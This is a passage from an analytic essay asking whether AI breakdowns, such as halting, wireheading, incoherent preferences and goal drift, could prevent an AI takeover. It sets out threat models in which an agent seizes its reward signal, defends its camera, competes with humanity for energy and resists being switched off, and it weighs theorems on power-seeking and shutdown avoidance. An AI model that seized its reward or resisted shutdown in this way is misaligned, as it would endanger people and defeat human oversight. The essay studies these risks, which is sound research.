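### When a vital system stops

An agent that does nothing can still be dangerous if people depend on it. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if an AI that controlled the world halted, its infrastructure would stop, but its robots might keep working without supervision, and military drones could start a war. They expect halting to be more dangerous the more advanced the AI is. This scenario happens after a takeover, so it doesn't support the idea that failure would prevent one.

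Ordinary dependence could also lead to disaster. Imagine that 100 cities each let an AI run their water supply, and each AI has a 1% chance of halting on any given day. If the AIs fail independently, about one city a day loses its supply, and its neighbours can send tankers. If all the cities use the same model and it has a fault that stops every copy at once, all 100 lose their supply together about once every 100 days. The average number of failures is the same, but no city has neighbours that can help. If each city has two days of stored water and repairs take five, everyone goes without for three days.

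Cities could reduce this risk by using different models, or by keeping engineers who can run the pumps by hand. But councils may stop paying for engineers they haven't needed for ten years. Cappelen and colleagues expect people to build AI so deeply into their lives and economies that further development becomes harder and harder to resist. An AI that halts once in ten years could do more damage than one that halts every week, because nobody would rely on the second one.

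### Why an agent might fight for its reward

An agent that has seized its own success signal might seem to need nothing more from the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent could still come into conflict with people. In an article that The Decoder republished from the news site The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the reasoning with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1:

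1. The agent sees the number through a camera, and this number is its reward.
2. Its past rewards match both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so the agent considers both explanations.
3. If it can test them without risking much reward, it does so, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
4. Its reward matches the number on the paper. From then on, the agent tries to maximise what the camera sees, whatever the box displays.

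The agent then has to protect the camera. It can always use more energy to reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it competes with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have none left to survive on if an agent could gain that much power and would win a direct contest with humans.

How far the agent goes should depend on how much it values the distant future. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 a day while the camera is safe and uses a discount factor of 0.99, so its discounted total can be at most 100. Reducing the daily chance of losing the camera from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the expected total from about 91 to 99.99. Perfect safety would add only 0.01. If fighting people for their energy carried more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the camera, the agent would do better to leave them alone.

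With a discount factor of 0.999999, the highest possible total is a million, and a one-in-a-million daily risk cuts it to about half a million, so this agent has a lot to gain from more protection. Either agent would also have reason to act if people were about to switch it off. Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons as a possible remedy, but have concerns about this and the other remedies they consider.

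Wireheading therefore violates only one assumption of the takeover model, that the agent's goal is about the world. An agent that fortifies its camera still has to plan well and keep the same goal. If it also made random errors or lost track of its plans, it might be much less dangerous.

### How many systems would have to fail?

For failure to protect anyone from a takeover, almost every advanced AI has to fail. As an illustration, suppose there are 100 such systems and each has a 1% chance of avoiding every disabling failure. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one avoids failure is:

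1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If 100 systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one avoids failure is below 1% only if each system's chance is below about one in 10,000. With a million systems, each one's chance would have to be below about one in 100 million.

The 1% is an invented figure, and real systems wouldn't be independent. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same flaws. The next table keeps the 1% chance but divides the systems into groups that always succeed or fail together:

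| How the 100 systems are related | Chance that at least one avoids failure |
|---|---|
| All independent | 63% |
| Ten groups of ten | 9.6% |
| Two groups of 50 | 2% |
| One group of 100 | 1% |

Shared flaws make a takeover less likely, although they make the water outage worse. But if one system in the group avoids failure, the others do too. In the last row, there is a 99% chance that no system works and a 1% chance that all 100 do. A hundred capable systems with the same harmful goal could be worse than one.

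Developers also keep building new models. If a new group replaced the old one every year, and each had the same 1% chance of avoiding failure, the chance that at least one group avoided it within 50 years would be about 39%. In discussing safety measures, Cappelen and colleagues note that small risks accumulate over time unless they are perfectly correlated.

None of these figures is the probability of a takeover. To take over, a system that avoids failure would also need a harmful goal and an opportunity to act on it, and people or other AIs might stop it.

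### Would developers keep a system that fails?

The chance of avoiding failure is also likely to rise, because developers repair or replace systems that don't work. Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar pressure on AIs that are indifferent to people. If a company built very intelligent AIs that immediately left Earth without harming anyone, its engineers would try again to build ones they could use. They would do the same if their AIs halted, or rigged their own meters and stopped pumping.

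This selection works best on failures that appear in testing. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking down each day. It has a 74% chance of passing a 30-day trial but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. Customers who only need month-long jobs might keep buying agents that couldn't carry out a ten-year plan. Some failures might never appear in ordinary work. For example, an agent that would stop working if it considered an infinite universe might run pumps for decades without considering one.

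Customers may not want AIs to have every trait that a takeover requires. Grace points out that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little commercial reason to train AIs that do. An agent that mainly wants to win its current timed chess game shouldn't spend time gathering resources to play better chess later. Employers also often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. Selection will probably remove most paralysis and many random breakdowns, but it could leave an AI that does its job well and doesn't want to take over the world.

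### Can an AI be useful without maximising anything?

Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without maximising a utility function "pseudo-agents". In her view, every physical agent is one, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. Some are close to maximisers. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a thermostat of this type might buy research, influence its owner's culture and build a mining empire. A "weak" pseudo-agent doesn't look for new ways to reach its goal or try to make itself more consistent.

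Such a system could consist of a huge number of simple rules. At the waterworks, one rule might be "if the tank is less than half full, start the second pump". With enough good rules, the system could run the whole supply well. But it would have no reason to seize a power station unless a rule required it, and no rule would lead it to think about improving itself.

This is a better reason for optimism than internal failure, because the system succeeds at its assigned goal and the council has no reason to replace it with something more dangerous. But Grace says she doesn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces. She also thinks humans are already close enough to maximisers to be alarming, even though they may not be very far along that scale.

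Omohundro would expect many pseudo-agents to become more coherent. Critics dispute both whether "coherence arguments" like his work and what they would prove.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that a utility function over whole histories of actions can describe any behaviour. For an agent that switches between two reservoirs all day, the function could give 1 to every history in which the agent switches and 0 to all others. The agent would then count as a perfect maximiser, but it would have no use for more power. Rohin Shah made this objection in a 2018 post, *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior*. To predict that an agent will seek power, a theorist has to add an assumption about what its utility function covers, such as litres of water in the world.

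*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that rationality doesn't require coherence, partly because an agent's preferences may have gaps. Suppose the water agent has no preference between a northern and a southern borehole, and still has none if the northern one comes with a free pump. It might swap the northern borehole and pump for the southern one, then swap that for the northern one without the pump, losing the pump for nothing. But it can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It then can't be exploited in this way, even though no utility function fits its preferences.

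The same paper questions, as Bostrom did, whether coherence is always worth the computation it takes. Attempts to become more coherent may also fail. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it values oranges and pears inconsistently, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

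The critics are right that coherence alone doesn't lead to a desire for power. But developers deliberately train agents to produce results in the world, and that training could make an agent goal-directed even if no theorem implies it. Grace accepts that there is probably some pressure towards coherence, but says nobody knows how strong it is or how goal-directed an AI would have to be to cause a disaster.

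### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Other theorists have tried to prove more directly that AIs will seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that the argument for instrumental convergence can run together:

- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue power.
- Many are likely to pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity.

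The third claim must be true for a takeover to happen, but it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

Thorstad examines a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe is divided into regions and the agent's utility is the sum of each region's value. If the state of the farms can change the water agent's utility by at most 5, and taking their water would add 8 in the city, the best plan takes the water. If the farms could change its utility by as much as 20, the theorem would no longer guarantee this. Thorstad objects that the designers choose how much the farms matter, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to choose too low a number. They might still do so by mistake, but showing that this is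 likely would take a separate argument.

Alexander Turner and others later proved a theorem based on counting possible reward functions. In a simple version, an agent can switch itself off or settle permanently into one of three working states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Switching off gets the highest reward in 6 of them and a working state does in the other 18, so most assignments give the agent a reason to stay on.

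In reply, Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. There it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If six of nine states are in Dreamland and each state has a different reward, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in two thirds of the possible assignments. By the same counting, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. A defender of the theorem could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the six states are much the same and value them alike, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do. If the number does predict it, developers can make agents safer by telling them about Dreamland.

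This is a convincing objection to counting reward functions, but it doesn't show that a trained agent would let people switch it off. A water agent whose goal is measured in litres has a reason to stay on, and that reason doesn't depend on how many states are counted.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents that are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. As Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon, an AI could understand those reasons without caring about them. Thorstad answers that theorists have to argue for this lack of moral motivation and can't just assume it. He is probably right about the theorems. None of his objections depends on the AI being incompetent, since an agent with several goals might achieve them all without wanting to rule anyone.

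### Is internal failure a survival story?

Cappelen and colleagues describe four main "survival stories", or ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Internal failure could play a part in each of them:

| Survival story | What protects humanity | How internal failure could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI | Nobody can repair a failure that keeps AIs weak |
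| Cultural plateau | People ban research into more powerful AI | A serious breakdown persuades them to do it |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | An AI's harmful goal changes or loses its meaning |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous AIs | A dangerous AI gives itself away through a mistake |

How a failure is best classified depends on when it happens. Cappelen and colleagues call an AI "extremely powerful" if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. A failure that always stops AIs from developing those abilities belongs under technical plateau. Such a failure would protect people for the few thousand years the analysis covers only if no developer or AI could repair it. Limits on computation and proof are permanent, but they don't seem to rule out very powerful systems. Developers could probably repair many of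 the other failures.

Cappelen and colleagues describe an edge case they call "incredible good luck", in which AIs try to destroy humanity but go wrong at every attempt. This is the closest match to a powerful AI failing because of its own flaws. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that 20 attempts all go wrong is only 12%. A flaw that ruined every attempt in the same way would protect humanity better, until someone repaired it.

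A breakdown might also protect people by frightening them into a ban. According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident is more likely to do this if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and a small change to the system couldn't have prevented it. Internal failures often don't meet the last condition. After the 100 cities lost their water, for example, the developers could say they had found and fixed the fault.

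Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of four protections fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If all four chances are 50%, the risk is 6.25%, and if all four are 90%, it is about 66%. These figures illustrate the method and are not forecasts. If internal failure were a fifth protection with a 10% chance of working after the others had failed, it would reduce the 6.25% to about 5.6%. It would need a 90% chance of working to reduce the risk tenfold. If an estimate already includes internal failure under technical plateau, adding it as a fifth protection would count it twice.

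The accounts of failure have very different implications for danger, partly because they assume different amounts of competence:

| Account | Rationality it assumes | Takeover assumption it drops | Main evidence | What it implies for danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover model | Consistent, far-sighted pursuit of one goal | None | Philosophical arguments and disputed theorems | Very high if the AI has a harmful goal and enough ability |
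| Limits on search and prediction | The best reasoning its resources allow | Adequate beliefs and planning | Mathematics and experience with existing programs | Ambitious plans fail more often, but gathering resources becomes more useful |
| Limits on proof | Perfect logic | Adequate beliefs and planning | Theorems | May slow an AI that demands proof, but not one that accepts good evidence |
| Paralysis | Ideal expected-utility maximiser | Preferences that rank its options | Theorems and philosophical arguments | Depends on the fallback rule |
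| Pascal's mugging | Ideal expected-utility maximiser | Adequate beliefs about tiny probabilities | Thought experiments | Could be extreme, because a tiny probability can justify any harm |
| Beliefs it never tests | Ideal Bayesian learner | Adequate beliefs | Theorems with unusual priors | Usually low, unless its fixed routine is harmful |
| Fatal exploration | Ideal learner that must eventually find the best policy | Adequate beliefs | Theorems | High for people nearby until it destroys or incapacitates itself |
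| Changing goals | Perfect or nearly perfect reasoner | A stable goal | Theorems about worst cases | Depends on the new goal |
| Ontological crisis | Good reasoner with an outdated goal | A goal that keeps its meaning | Arguments and a very small test | Low if it stops, high if it misapplies the old goal |
| Wireheading | Anything from a simple program to an ideal agent | A goal about the world | Theoretical arguments and experiments | Low for a weak agent, possibly very high for one that defends its signal |
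| Self-destruction | Ideal agent, sometimes with a false view of itself | A correct view of itself, or a reason to survive | Theorems and thought experiments | Ends the agent, but can harm people who depend on it |
| Random errors | None | Consistent behaviour | Repeated tests of language models | Accidents more than takeover |
| Goal drift in long tasks | None | A stable goal | Experiments with agents | Offers less protection as agents improve |
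| Late-stage halting | Enough competence to take over first | Reliable operation after the takeover | Mostly speculation | Catastrophic if people depend on the AI |
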